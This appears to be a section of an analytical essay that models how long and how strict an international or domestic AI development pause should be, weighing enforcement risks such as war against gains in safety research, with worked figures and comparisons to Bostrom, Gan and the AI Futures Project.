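If AI jumps from today's systems to much stronger ones, people will have missed the chance to learn from the systems in between and adapt to them. Bostrom counts this among the dangers of an overhang. Safety researchers would miss that chance too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier, because findings from weak systems may not hold for strong ones and because more capable systems could do some of the research themselves.

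They answer that slower development gives researchers more time to learn from each generation of systems before the next one arrives. If developers go half as fast, each generation remains the best available for twice as long. They also point out that laws and institutions take time to adjust, however good the AI is. This is a strong argument for a steady slowdown, but it applies only partly to a halt followed by a rush. A halt gives researchers many years with one generation and then, if developers catch up quickly, less time than usual with each later one.

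Work done during a halt may then be unable to reduce part of the launch risk. Suppose that 5 of the 20 points of risk in the base case come from problems that appear only in systems nobody has yet built. The best pause would last about 28 years and succeed 91.5 percent of the time. That is close to the success rate when a pause adds a fixed 5 points of risk. But here a launch today would face the same 5 points, so even a short pause would still be worthwhile, which it would not be if the pause added them.

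Bostrom's late pause would avoid this problem, but Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the last safe moment may miss it. They also doubt that early human-level systems could solve the alignment problem quickly, and more capable systems would be more dangerous to build. Their treaty would instead address the missing experience when development resumes. The conditions for resuming might include years of success in solving alignment problems and a single, internationally monitored project to develop stronger AI cautiously. Such a project could build the intermediate systems slowly, which would restore some of the lost experience and prevent a race to use the stockpiled chips.

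## How much does the choice matter when the total harm is the same?

The earlier worked examples used harms of different sizes, so their best pauses differ because of both the size of the harm and its form. Fixing the size isolates the effect of the form. Without enforcement risk, a ten-year pause in the base case succeeds 91.7 percent of the time. The comparison here assumes that enforcement lowers that rate by one twentieth, to 87.1 percent, and sets each parameter to the value that produces this reduction. Figures without a named source are again illustrative arithmetic.

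| Form of the harm | Parameter | Success lost in a 1-year pause | Success lost in a 30-year pause | Best pause (years) | Success with the best pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shock | κ = 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30.1 | 91.3% |
| Annual hazard | e = 0.513% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 12.4 | 87.3% |
| Multiplier on later risk | M = 1.63 | 13.9% | 0.6% | 34.9 | 95.6% |
| Fixed addition to later risk | a = 4.63 points | 5.7% | 4.7% | 30.5 | 91.6% |
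| Yearly addition to later risk | b = 0.463 points | 0.6% | 14.0% | 12.9 | 87.4% |
| Overhang that slows the fall in risk | o = 0.049 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 46 | 93.7% |

The harm to a ten-year pause is the same in every row, but the best pause ranges from 12 to 46 years. Whether the harm comes before or after work resumes explains little of this range. The best pauses for a war in the first week and for a fixed addition to launch risk decades later are within six months of each other. The same is true of an annual hazard during the pause and a launch risk that grows with every year of the pause. Among the harms that come after work resumes, the best pause ranges from 13 to 46 years.

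The two columns of losses explain the pattern. Let D(T) be the share of success that enforcement destroys in a pause of T years, so that the success probability is (1 − D) times what it would be without enforcement. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the condition for the best pause:

r·P/(1 − P) − λ = D′/(1 − D),

where P is the launch risk without enforcement and D′ is the yearly change in D. The left side is the proportional gain from one more year of waiting, and the right side is the rate at which the harm grows. For a shock the right side is zero, so the best pause is the same as in the basic model. For an annual hazard it is e. A constant multiplier does less damage as the pause lengthens, because less risk remains for it to multiply, so the right side is negative and the planner waits past year 30. The overhang's harm grows for the first 12 or 13 years and then shrinks, which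 is why it favours such a long pause.

### Larger and smaller harms

The forms agree better when the harm is small. The next table gives the best pause, in years, for three sizes of harm.

| Success lost in a ten-year pause | Single shock | Annual hazard | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.1 | 23.2 | 31.2 |
| 5% | 30.1 | 12.4 | 34.9 |
| 20% | None | 0.6 | 42.6 |

At 20 percent, the choice of form affects even whether the planner should pause. Under the shock, 20 percent is above the break-even value of 16.7 percent, so the planner should launch today. Under the annual hazard, the planner can pause for about seven months, which is barely better than not pausing. Under the multiplier, the planner should pause for more than 40 years, and the pause succeeds 95 percent of the time.

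The choice of ten years is arbitrary, and it affects the comparison. If the annual hazard did 5 percent harm over five years, the best pause would be about 7 years. If it did the same harm over thirty years, the best pause would be about 20 years. To do that much harm to a thirty-year pause, a constant multiplier would have to be almost 6, which would put the launch risk above 100 percent at the start, so no constant multiplier can match the other forms at that length.

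In Gan's model, whether a ceiling on monthly hazard raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe can depend on what the analyst holds constant. If safety research is half as productive as in the main scenario and the underlying dangers of AI stay the same, the risk at full speed rises to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. If Gan keeps that lower productivity but rescales the dangers so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the same ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points.

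Gan also makes the closest published comparison of cases with equal total harm, though the danger comes from AI and not from enforcement. The comparison holds the total risk at full speed at 75 percent and varies how much of it falls after the takeoff. A ceiling that uses a year of delay cuts the risk by 10.5 percentage points if all the danger falls within the takeoff, by 19.8 points if a quarter of it comes afterwards, and by 52.3 points if most of it does. A year-long pause devoted to safety research cuts the risk by 54 to 56 points in all three cases. The ceiling's effect varies more because the ceiling produces much of its safety knowledge late, when only the later danger is left to reduce. A mistake about when the danger falls would therefore change the estimated benefit of the ceiling much more than that of the pause.

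### Planning for the wrong form

An analyst who estimates the size of the harm correctly but mistakes its form will choose the wrong pause. This table gives each plan's probability of success under each of the three main forms, with the harm at 5 percent.

| Plan | If the harm is a shock | If it is an annual hazard | If it is a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.1 years (best for a shock) | 91.3% | 82.4% | 95.5% |
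| 12.4 years (best for an annual hazard) | 88.4% | 87.3% | 89.5% |
| 34.9 years (best for a multiplier) | 91.2% | 80.2% | 95.6% |
| 22.6 years (compromise) | 90.9% | 85.2% | 94.4% |

Confusing a shock with a multiplier hardly matters, because a long pause is best in both cases. Mistaking an annual hazard for a shock loses about 5 points, compared with 2.9 points for the opposite mistake. If an analyst is choosing between the 12-year and 30-year plans and is sure the harm is either a shock or an annual hazard, they should take the shorter plan when the chance of an annual hazard is above about 37 percent.

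If the three forms are equally likely, a pause between the extremes, of 22.6 years, has the highest average success, at 90.2 percent. Knowing the true form in advance would raise that average by 1.2 points, to 91.4 percent. An analyst who refuses to assign probabilities could instead minimize the worst-case regret by choosing a pause of about 21 years. Whichever form is true, that pause is at most 1.6 points worse than the best plan for that form.

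The forms of harm can also occur together. An international ban might begin with a confrontation, need dangerous policing for decades and end in a hurried restart. If each of these accounted for an equal share of the same 5 percent loss, the best pause would be 22.2 years, close to the compromise for an analyst who does not know which form applies. Even a small annual hazard has a large effect on the best pause. If half of the harm were a shock and half an annual hazard, the best pause would be 17.6 years, and if only a tenth were annual, it would be 26 years.

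All these plans are the same for the first twelve years, so a government could begin the pause and decide later how long to continue. Avoiding a catastrophe during that time would reveal little about whether the risk was a shock or an annual hazard. If the government initially thought the two equally likely, then after 12.4 years without a catastrophe it should put the chance of an annual hazard at 49.7 percent, because the chance of getting that far is almost the same under both. Near misses would be more informative. Accusations and military alerts that were as frequent in year ten as in year one would suggest an annual hazard, while ones that stopped after the first confrontation would suggest a shock.

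### When the form matters less, and when it matters more

If safety research is fast, the best pause is short under every form, and planning for the wrong form does little harm. With research at 0.5 a year instead of 0.10, and the same values of κ, e and M, the best pauses are 9.2 years for the shock, 5.6 for the annual hazard and 10.2 for the multiplier. The worst mistake is then to plan for a multiplier when the danger is annual. It makes the outcome 1.6 points worse, compared with 7.1 in the base case. This is partly because fast research leaves very little risk to multiply, so the multiplier does almost no harm.

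Slow research has the opposite effect. At a rate of 0.02 a year, the best pause is 72 years under the shock and 96 years under the multiplier, but under the annual hazard it is best not to pause.

For someone who supports a pause, a shock can be a less favourable assumption than an annual hazard. The two are set to do equal harm over ten years, so the annual hazard does less harm in any shorter pause. If the background hazard were 1 percent a year, every worthwhile pause would be fairly short. The shock would rule out pausing, while the annual hazard would allow a pause of about 4 years with an 81.5 percent chance of success. Under the multiplier, the best pause would improve on launching today by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

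This matters for agreements that cannot last long. In Gan's model of a pause agreement, two rivals cooperate only while the monitoring needed to deter secret work costs no more than either of them gains from the agreement. As the pause goes on, a cheater could catch up faster, so deterrence needs more monitoring. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Doubling the cost makes cooperation impossible from the start.

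In the base case, a pause of 18.9 months would succeed 82.1 percent of the time with the annual hazard, 78.6 percent with the shock and 72.0 percent with the multiplier. Only the pause with the annual hazard is better than launching today. With the shock, a pause of 31.8 months would succeed 80.2 percent of the time, so cheaper monitoring would be just enough to make that pause worthwhile.

Gan's result also gives a reason to expect the annual danger to rise. This is an inference, because the rivals in the model can resume development but cannot go to war. If the annual danger started at zero and grew by the same amount each year, with the total over ten years still 5 percent, the best pause would shorten from 12.4 to 8.3 years.

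Short pauses can also cause a computer search to miss the best plan. With a 5 percent shock, a program that starts from no pause and tries small extensions will select launching today and never reach the much better plans around year 30. Houlden found a related mistake in an extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. A correction from August 2025 explains that the original code had found local rather than global optima, and that pausing is optimal in some cases under the new code.

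### Counting one war twice

Suppose an analyst estimates that a ten-year ban carries a 5 percent risk of a war that ends civilisation. The analyst is unsure how to model the war, so enters it both as a shock of 5 percent and as an annual hazard of 0.513 percent. Because the war is now counted twice, a ten-year pause loses 9.75 percent of its chance of success instead of 5 percent, and the best available plan succeeds 83.0 percent of the time. The correct figure is 91.3 percent if the war is a shock, or 87.3 percent if it is an annual hazard. If the analyst also reasons that war makes AI development more reckless and adds a multiplier of 1.63, the best plan succeeds 80.5 percent of the time. Launching today succeeds 80 percent of the time, so counting the same risk three times removes almost all of the estimated benefit of a pause.

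It is easy to count the same war twice because published discussions describe it in several ways. McAleese treats war as a factor that could increase the risk from AI, which suggests a multiplier, while a war that destroys civilisation before the launch belongs in the exponent. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire has separate entries for sharper rivalry between states, conflict over accusations of cheating, and longer exposure to dangers unrelated to AI. A war over a suspected secret laboratory could fit the first two, and a careless analyst might also include it in the third. An analyst who uses Bostrom's doubled death rate to represent the danger of a major war when AGI is near, and then adds an enforcement hazard for the same war, has counted it twice.

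An analyst can still let one kind of war affect two parameters by dividing its outcomes between them. Suppose that over ten years there is a 5 percent chance of war, that one war in five ends civilisation, and that after the others the survivors build AI with twice the launch risk. The fatal wars are a 1 percent hazard over the decade. There is a 4 percent chance of a nonfatal war, which doubles launch risk only in the futures where it happens, so the average multiplier among surviving futures is about 1.04, not 2. Together the two effects reduce a ten-year pause's chance of success by about 1.3 percent in relative terms. This counts each future once, because a war that ends civilisation can't also raise launch risk.

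### What "a 5 percent risk from enforcement" leaves out

If an expert puts the risk from enforcement at 5 percent and adds nothing more, an analyst cannot work out how long a pause should last. Each of the following readings fits the phrase:

- A 5 percent chance of catastrophe when enforcement begins makes the best pause 30 years.
- A 5 percent chance spread evenly over a century of enforcement makes it 26 years.
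- The same chance spread over thirty years makes it 20 years, and over ten years, 12.
- A 5 percent chance in every year rules out any pause.
- An extra 5 points of launch risk after the pause makes the best pause 31 years.

A second estimate would remove much of the ambiguity. The analyst could estimate the share of success lost to a ten-year pause, and then to a twenty-year pause. Someone who has a single shock in mind should answer 5 percent both times. For the twenty-year pause, the answer should be almost 10 percent with a constant annual hazard and a little under 2 percent with a constant multiplier. Two estimates will not separate every form, however. An overhang that grows throughout the pause gives 4.6 percent at twenty years, close to the answer for a shock, although its best pause is 16 years longer. A third estimate, for a forty-year pause, would help separate them, but it may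 be hard to estimate with confidence.

Published models of AI risk already depend on readings of this kind. The AI Futures Project judged that having outside assessors estimate each company's risk, under a government cap, could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan's companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and derives the productivity of safety research from it. The derivation gives a definite number only because the model already specifies how risk changes during and after the pause. The paper also varies the share of the danger that accumulates with time, one half in its main case, to test how much its results depend on it. An analyst could do the same for enforcement by keeping the 5 percent fixed and reporting the best pause under each form.

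## How does each choice change how strict a slowdown should be?

Every pause considered so far has been a complete halt. Most real proposals would restrict AI development without stopping it, and milder rules should provoke fewer confrontations. Let stringency, s, run from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a complete, fully enforced halt), and suppose that safety progress is proportional to it, at 0.10·s a year. The same safety research then takes twice as long under a half-strict slowdown as under a complete halt.

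Suppose also that each enforcement harm rises with the square of s. A mild rule mostly binds companies and countries that would have accepted it anyway, while the last steps towards a complete halt mean confronting those with the most to lose. With the letter e again standing for the annual enforcement hazard, the success probability is

W(T, s) = (1 − κs²) · exp[−(λ + es²)T] · (1 − [1 + (M − 1)s²] · p0 · exp(−0.10·s·T)).

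The planner now chooses the slowdown's length and strictness together, facing one type of harm at a time. At s = 1, each harm takes the equal-harm value used above: a shock of 5 percent, an annual hazard of 0.513 percent or a multiplier of 1.63. The results, and all figures below without a named source, are illustrative arithmetic.

| Form of the harm | Best complete halt | Success | Best strictness and length | Success |
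|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shock | 30 years | 91.3% | 0.63 for 40 years | 92.7% |
| Annual hazard | 12 years | 87.3% | 0.44 for 35 years | 89.3% |
| Multiplier on later risk | 35 years | 95.6% | 1 for 35 years | 95.6% |

If enforcement is a single shock, loosening the rules from a strictness of 1 to 0.63 cuts the shock from 5 percent to 2 percent but adds ten years of background hazard. If enforcement is dangerous every year, the slowdown should be looser still and nearly three times as long as the best complete halt. If the harm multiplies later risk, the planner should keep the halt complete, because a few extra years of fast research would undo the harm, while avoiding it would take decades of slow research.

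### The hazard borne per unit of safety progress

For the annual hazard, there is a simple rule for the best strictness. Write r(s) for the rate of safety progress at strictness s and e(s) for the enforcement hazard, and let x = r(s)·T be the total progress made before launch. The launch risk is then p0·exp(−x), whatever mix of strictness and length produced x. The hazard accumulated while waiting is [λ + e(s)]·T, which equals c(s)·x, where

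c(s) = [λ + e(s)]/r(s).

So the success probability is

W = exp[−c(s)·x] · (1 − p0·exp(−x)).

For any amount of research, W is higher when c, the hazard borne per unit of safety progress, is lower. The planner should therefore choose the strictness that minimises c, and then decide how much research to wait for. c does not depend on the initial launch risk, p0, so someone who puts that risk at 75 percent should want the same strictness as someone who puts it at 5 percent, but for 65 years instead of 3.

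With e(s) = es² and r(s) = rs,

c(s) = λ/(rs) + es/r.

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = √(λ/e), capped at 1. In the base case this is √(0.001/0.00513), or 0.44. At that strictness, the enforcement hazard equals the background hazard.

A long, mild slowdown can be safer than a short, strict one because the yearly enforcement hazard falls faster than the length grows. Lowering the launch risk from 20 to 5.8 percent takes a little over 12 years of complete halt, which accumulates an enforcement hazard of 0.064 and a background hazard, from other dangers, of 0.012. At half strictness, the same research takes 25 years. The yearly enforcement hazard falls to a quarter, so its total halves to 0.032, while the background total doubles to 0.025. At quarter strictness, the research takes 50 years, and the increase in background hazard outweighs the further drop in enforcement hazard.

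Slowdowns that differ widely in strictness and length can succeed almost as often as the best one. A slowdown of strictness 0.30 for 49 years and one of 0.65 for 22 years both succeed 88.8 percent of the time, half a percentage point below the best plan. A government that doubts that its successors will keep an agreement for half a century can choose the stricter, shorter plan with little loss in the chance of success.

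A higher background hazard calls for more strictness because it makes a slow path more dangerous. If the hazard, λ, were 1 percent a year, a complete halt of about 4 years would be best. If it were 0.003 percent, McAleese's total for state risks, the formula would give a slowdown with a strictness of 0.08, lasting more than 400 years. Nobody can plan on constant hazards or a functioning treaty for that long, so the result is better read as a reason to doubt the assumptions than as a policy.

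### If the length is fixed

Politics or foreign competition may determine how long a slowdown can last, in which case the planner can choose only how strict it is. The next table gives the best strictness for each of several lengths, with the probability of success in brackets.

| Length of slowdown | Single shock | Annual hazard | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.24 (80.2%) | 1 (81.4%) | No slowdown (80.0%) |
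| 5 years | 0.77 (83.4%) | 1 (85.2%) | 0.45 (81.6%) |
| 10 years | 0.87 (87.3%) | 0.88 (87.3%) | 1 (87.1%) |
| 20 years | 0.81 (91.1%) | 0.61 (88.8%) | 1 (93.7%) |
| 40 years | 0.63 (92.7%) | 0.40 (89.2%) | 1 (95.5%) |

Under an annual hazard, any slowdown shorter than about 7.7 years should be a complete halt, because there is little time for the danger to accumulate. Under a single shock, a one-year slowdown should be very mild, because a complete halt would bring the whole shock but gain only one year of research, and would succeed only 77.7 percent of the time. For a ten-year slowdown, the recommended strictness is nearly the same under all three forms.

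### Where the case for a mild slowdown fails

The assumption that the enforcement hazard rises with the square of s is a guess, and the results depend on it. If the annual enforcement hazard were proportional to s, the total hazard per unit of safety progress would be λ/(rs) + e/r. The enforcement part, e/r, is the same at every strictness, so loosening the rules only prolongs exposure to other dangers, and a complete halt is best. If the enforcement hazard rises with s to the power n, a partial slowdown is best only when n exceeds 1 + λ/e, which is about 1.2 in the base case.

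When the risk is instead a single shock, even one proportional to strictness (s), the planner should set s to about 0.72 for 37 years. A longer slowdown does not make the shock larger, so a milder start still reduces the risk. However, this raises the chance of success only from 91.3 to 91.6 percent.

Harm may also jump at a certain strictness, for instance where sanctions stop working and only military force can secure compliance. Suppose the annual hazard is 0.1 percent up to that point and 0.513 percent beyond it. If the jump comes at a strictness of 0.6, the planner should keep the slowdown just below that level for 30 years, which succeeds 91.1 percent of the time. If it comes at 0.2, rules that avoid force achieve too little, and the planner should accept the higher hazard and impose a complete halt for 12 years. A slowdown just strict enough to require military force is the worst of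 these options, because it brings the full hazard and still forgoes much of the research.

Partial restrictions might also produce less safety progress than the proportional assumption implies. Companies could satisfy a weak rule by relabelling their work, and researchers might get little useful time until development slows a great deal. If safety progress rises with the square of s, as the annual enforcement hazard does, a half-strict slowdown produces a quarter of the research of a complete halt and a quarter of the annual hazard. A milder slowdown then has no advantage, and a complete halt is best again. Under the same assumption, the best strictness with a single shock rises from 0.63 to 0.85. If instead the first 40 percent of strictness produced no safety progress, and progress rose in a straight line from there, a complete halt would also be best under the annual hazard.

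Somebody might also launch before a mild slowdown ends. The formulas assume that nobody does, which is more plausible for a complete halt. Suppose the yearly chance of a premature, catastrophic launch is q(1 − s), which is zero only at full strictness. The best strictness under the annual hazard is then √[(λ + q)/e]. If q is 0.2 percent a year, the best strictness rises from 0.44 to 0.76 and the best length falls to 17 years. If q is above about 0.4 percent, a complete halt is best.

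### Four ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for domestic regulation, which differ in kind as well as in strictness:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, enforced, for example, by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Compute floors, which reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
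- A lag on research models, so that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- A cap on risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The pause is closest to s = 1, although companies could still prepare training data and make their existing models cheaper to run. The strictness of the compute floors depends on how an analyst measures it. The AI Futures Project assumes that the floors leave 5 percent of computing power for capability research, and that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. The total of 10 percent is a fifth of the 50 percent that Gan assumes laboratories normally use, so the floors remove four fifths of capability research when it is measured by computing power (s = 0.8). But in Gan's model research speed rises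 only with the square root of computing power, so the floors reduce speed by about 55 percent (s = 0.55). Harm here rises with the square of s, so using 0.8 instead of 0.55 more than doubles the estimated danger.

The lag becomes stricter as AI progress speeds up, so it has little effect while progress is slow and the most effect in a fast takeoff. The risk cap's strictness also adjusts automatically, since a company with a strong safety case may proceed.

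Gan's simulations offer some evidence that mild rules reduce risk almost as much as strict ones. Gan sets the compute floors and a pause devoted to safety research so that each uses a year of delay at the main estimate of research productivity. The floors spread that delay over a 30-month takeoff, while the pause takes it all at once. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, the floors lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points and the pause by 21 to 68. If safety research achieves nothing, however, the floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points and a research-model lag raises it by 16.8, because the laboratory spends longer with dangerous systems without learning anything.

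The AI Futures Project objects to a constant restriction on computing power. Such a restriction adds most of the time while capabilities are low, but the project wants it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and capable systems could help with the research. It considers a well-run risk cap ideal, but thinks risk caps are the option most open to abuse. A hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder under a rule based on chip counts. Two rules that slow AI equally could therefore carry very different enforcement risks.

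In the project's view, domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so before China catches up. The case for strictness over such a short period depends on whether the danger comes from starting the policy or from maintaining it. A purely domestic rule need not involve an ultimatum to anyone abroad, which is a reason to expect only a small shock when it starts and to favour the stricter options.

### Can a regulator promise both a ceiling and a deadline?

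A regulator who caps risk chooses how much danger is acceptable and accepts whatever delay that requires, while one who uses a compute floor or a pause chooses the delay and accepts the resulting danger. A regulator worried about a foreign rival may want to promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a deadline, and Gan works out the conditions under which that is possible.

In Gan's main scenario, the combined hazard from three companies may not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each company. With the year of delay Gan allows, the takeoff may last at most 30 months. Without safety research, the final system would pose about 57 times the permitted hazard just by being in use, so researchers would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to meet the limit. If every chip were devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures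 Project's judgments, and the full reduction would take 17.2 months.

If safety research is less productive, the work takes proportionally longer, and it no longer fits into 30 months once productivity falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Below that level, the regulator cannot keep both promises, however it arranges pauses and restrictions. Gan's formula also applies to the tighter ceiling in the AI Futures Project's example, 1 percent per company. With three companies, meeting that ceiling would require at least 0.64 of the fitted productivity.

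The 0.57 is necessary but not sufficient, because it leaves no chips for building the system. Gan finds a policy that works at 0.69. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its normal development path with one eighth of its computing power and keeps the rest on safety. This policy leaves the 8 percent chance of catastrophe mentioned earlier. Customers receive no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

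A regulator therefore cannot always choose a slowdown's strictness and length separately. If research productivity were half the fitted value, a takeoff under Gan's ceiling would last at least 34 months, four months past the deadline. To meet the deadline, the regulator would have to raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month.

### Plan A and a global ban

Some international proposals call for longer slowdowns. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the group's recommended scenario, called Plan A, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The slowdown's strictness varies over time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how both countries first raise a shared ceiling on capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

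Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to go more slowly. The agreement might collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. By the plan's estimate, inspectors would miss up to 1.5 percent of existing chips, which a cheater might need somewhat more than a decade to turn into a decisive advantage. The essay also mentions that training gets cheaper during a long delay, and that the world remains exposed to dangers other than AI.

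Most of these dangers would exist even under fairly mild rules, so in the formula for the annual case they act like background hazard and favour a slowdown that is both stricter and shorter. For a ten-year delay, the best strictness in the base case is at least 0.87 under all three forms of harm. Plan A is looser than that in its early years, but the base case leaves out what more capable systems could contribute to safety research.

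In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if Plan A happens. That figure covers the whole plan and does not separate out the risk from enforcement. He also expects that if the agreement failed, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they would otherwise have had. The plan's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the deal. This would lower the multiplier on later risk, but destroying them just as trust collapsed could start a crisis, adding a shock at the end of the slowdown.

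The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter, banning training runs above a limit that some released models already exceed. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted computation and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. The treaty's members would enforce it worldwide, on research as well as training. Scher and colleagues also describe a version that builds up to the full agreement in stages, which would let governments see how much resistance each step met before taking the next.

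Stricter rules on research could also slow safety work. Plan A would require companies to publish their AI research, while the treaty would forbid some of that research. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant calls for penalties on sharing new ideas about AI. A reply warns that such limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and the safety cases for new systems. If so, safety progress might be greatest under rules short of the strictest, and tightening them further would only increase the danger.

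### Is a stricter agreement more dangerous?

The assumption that harm rises with strictness is open to dispute. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war lower under an agreed halt than under threats of sabotage, and they rate the risk of a harmful permanent outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium in both cases. If they are right, the great powers' consent matters more than how much the rules forbid. A complete halt that both powers want could be safer to enforce than a mild limit that one imposes on the other.

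The AI Futures Project warns that an international pause without preparation might require each country to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips. If countries had prepared equipment that restricts chips to running existing models, inspectors could allow ordinary use and still prevent training. The same halt on new capabilities would then disrupt much less and might provoke less resistance.

Inspections can be strict or lenient even when the limits on AI stay the same. In Gan's agreement game, deterring a secret advance at the start of a pause requires only a 32 percent chance of detecting it in time, because a cheater who is caught also loses the benefits of cooperation. Reducing a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses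 and leaves out the danger that inspections expose military secrets.

None of these proposals or models estimates how enforcement harm rises with strictness. The AI Futures Project gives example thresholds, Scher and colleagues list drawbacks, and Barnett and Scher rate whole scenarios. An analyst could begin by asking experts about the risk at two levels of strictness instead of one. If an expert thinks that enforcing a complete halt for ten years carries a 5 percent risk, a ten-year slowdown half as strict should carry about 2.5 percent if harm is proportional to strictness, and about 1.3 percent if it rises with the square of strictness. In the base case with an annual hazard, an answer of 2.5 percent supports a complete halt for 12 years, while 1.3 percent supports a slowdown less than half as strict for 35 years.

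## Does it matter whether the model counts present people or the whole future?

The success probability, W, leaves out every death that does not end civilisation, including deaths from old age during a long pause. That suits an impersonal view, but on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, those deaths are most of what matters. A long wait for safer AI can then be worse than a dangerous launch.

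Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout his paper on timing and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. But in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he showed that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile on impersonal grounds if they lowered existential risk.

### Life expectancy instead of survival

Bostrom's basic model maximises the remaining life expectancy of people alive today. Before the launch, they die at the rate mentioned earlier, m0 = 1/40 a year. He gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73). He assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once, and that after a safe launch, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This rate, m1, is 1/1400 a year, so people live another 1,400 years on average.

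If the launch comes after t years, life expectancy is

E(t) = [1 − exp(−m0·t)]/m0 + exp(−m0·t) · (1 − P(t))/m1,

where P(t) = p0·exp(−rt), as before. The first term is the average number of years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch, the chance that it goes well and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives an acceptable launch risk of (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), and the best date is

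t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If m1 were zero, this would be Binder's formula with the ordinary death rate in place of the background hazard. The death rate is 25 times as large as the background hazard in the base case, so present people should accept a launch risk of 19.4 percent, compared with about 1 percent on the impersonal view. (These figures, and those below without a named source, are illustrative arithmetic.)

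The base case starts with a launch risk of 20 percent, which is already close to acceptable for present people. The best pause for them is three and a half months, and an enforcement shock of about 1 in 8,000 would cancel its benefit. On the impersonal view, which counts the whole future, the best pause is 30 years, and it would take a shock of 16.7 percent to cancel the benefit. Rapid early safety progress would narrow that gap. If research reduced launch risk at a rate of 1.0 a year for the first year, a one-year pause could offset a shock of about 11.5 percent even for present people.

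### The same harm in both models

If the launch risk today is 50 percent and the other inputs are unchanged, the best pause is 39 years on the impersonal view and 9.5 years on the person-affecting view. Both pauses are long enough to compare how enforcement affects them. Bostrom's own table gives 9.4 years for the person-affecting view, because he defines safety progress as a 10 percent fall each year, which is slightly faster than an r of 0.10.

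The two plans call for pauses of 9.5 and 39 years. At a constant death rate, 62 percent of people alive today would die before the end of the longer pause. People alive today could expect 545 more years of life with the 39-year pause, 700 with an immediate launch, and 899 with the 9.5-year pause. But the shorter pause has only an 80 percent chance of securing the long-term future, compared with 95 percent for the longer one.

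The next table adds one enforcement harm at a time. Each loss is a share of what the best pause would achieve without enforcement risk, measured in success probability on the impersonal view and in life expectancy on the view that counts only present people.

| Harm from enforcement | Best pause, impersonal | Loss | Best pause, person-affecting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 years | – | 9.5 years | – |
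| Shock that kills everyone, 5% | 39 years | 5.0% | 9.5 years | 5.0% |
| Annual hazard of killing everyone, 0.5% | 22 years | 13.0% | 8.0 years | 4.2% |
| Multiplier on later launch risk, 1.5 | 43 years | 0.4% | 13.5 years | 9.2% |

The shock again leaves the best length of a pause unchanged, but a smaller shock is enough to rule out a pause if the model counts only present people, because they have less to gain from one. The break-even shock is about 47 percent on the impersonal view, which counts the whole future, and 22 percent on the person-affecting view, which counts only present people.

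Adding a hazard of 0.5 percent a year makes the yearly danger in the impersonal model six times as large, but it adds only a fifth to the ordinary death rate. Present people already lose so much by waiting that the extra danger shortens the pause that is best for them by only a year and a half.

The multiplier lengthens both pauses by four years. This delay barely reduces the value of the long-term future, but nearly a tenth of present people die during it. The overhang is therefore the most harmful item in the table when the model counts present people, though it hardly matters when the model counts the whole future.

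The person-affecting model is insensitive to an annual hazard only because current death rates are so high. If medicine cut ordinary mortality by 90 percent without superintelligence, the best pause for present people would be 34 years, and an enforcement hazard of 0.5 percent would shorten it to 21. That is close to the impersonal result. Bostrom likewise thinks that if people were individually and collectively safe, the person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious AI development.

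### One war, two sizes

The table assumes that every enforcement catastrophe kills everyone and ends the future, but most wars would do neither. In the LessWrong discussion of his paper, Bostrom points out that a big nuclear war could be devastating for existing people even if humanity recovered in the long run. An analyst therefore has to use a different number for the same war in each model.

Suppose enforcement brings a 1 percent yearly chance of a war that kills 30 percent of people and destroys the long-term future in 1 percent of cases. This adds 0.3 percentage points (0.01 × 0.30) to the yearly death rate of present people and 0.01 percentage points (0.01 × 0.01) to the yearly risk of losing the long-term future. The best pause falls from 9.5 to 8.5 years on the person-affecting view and from 39 to 38 years on the impersonal view.

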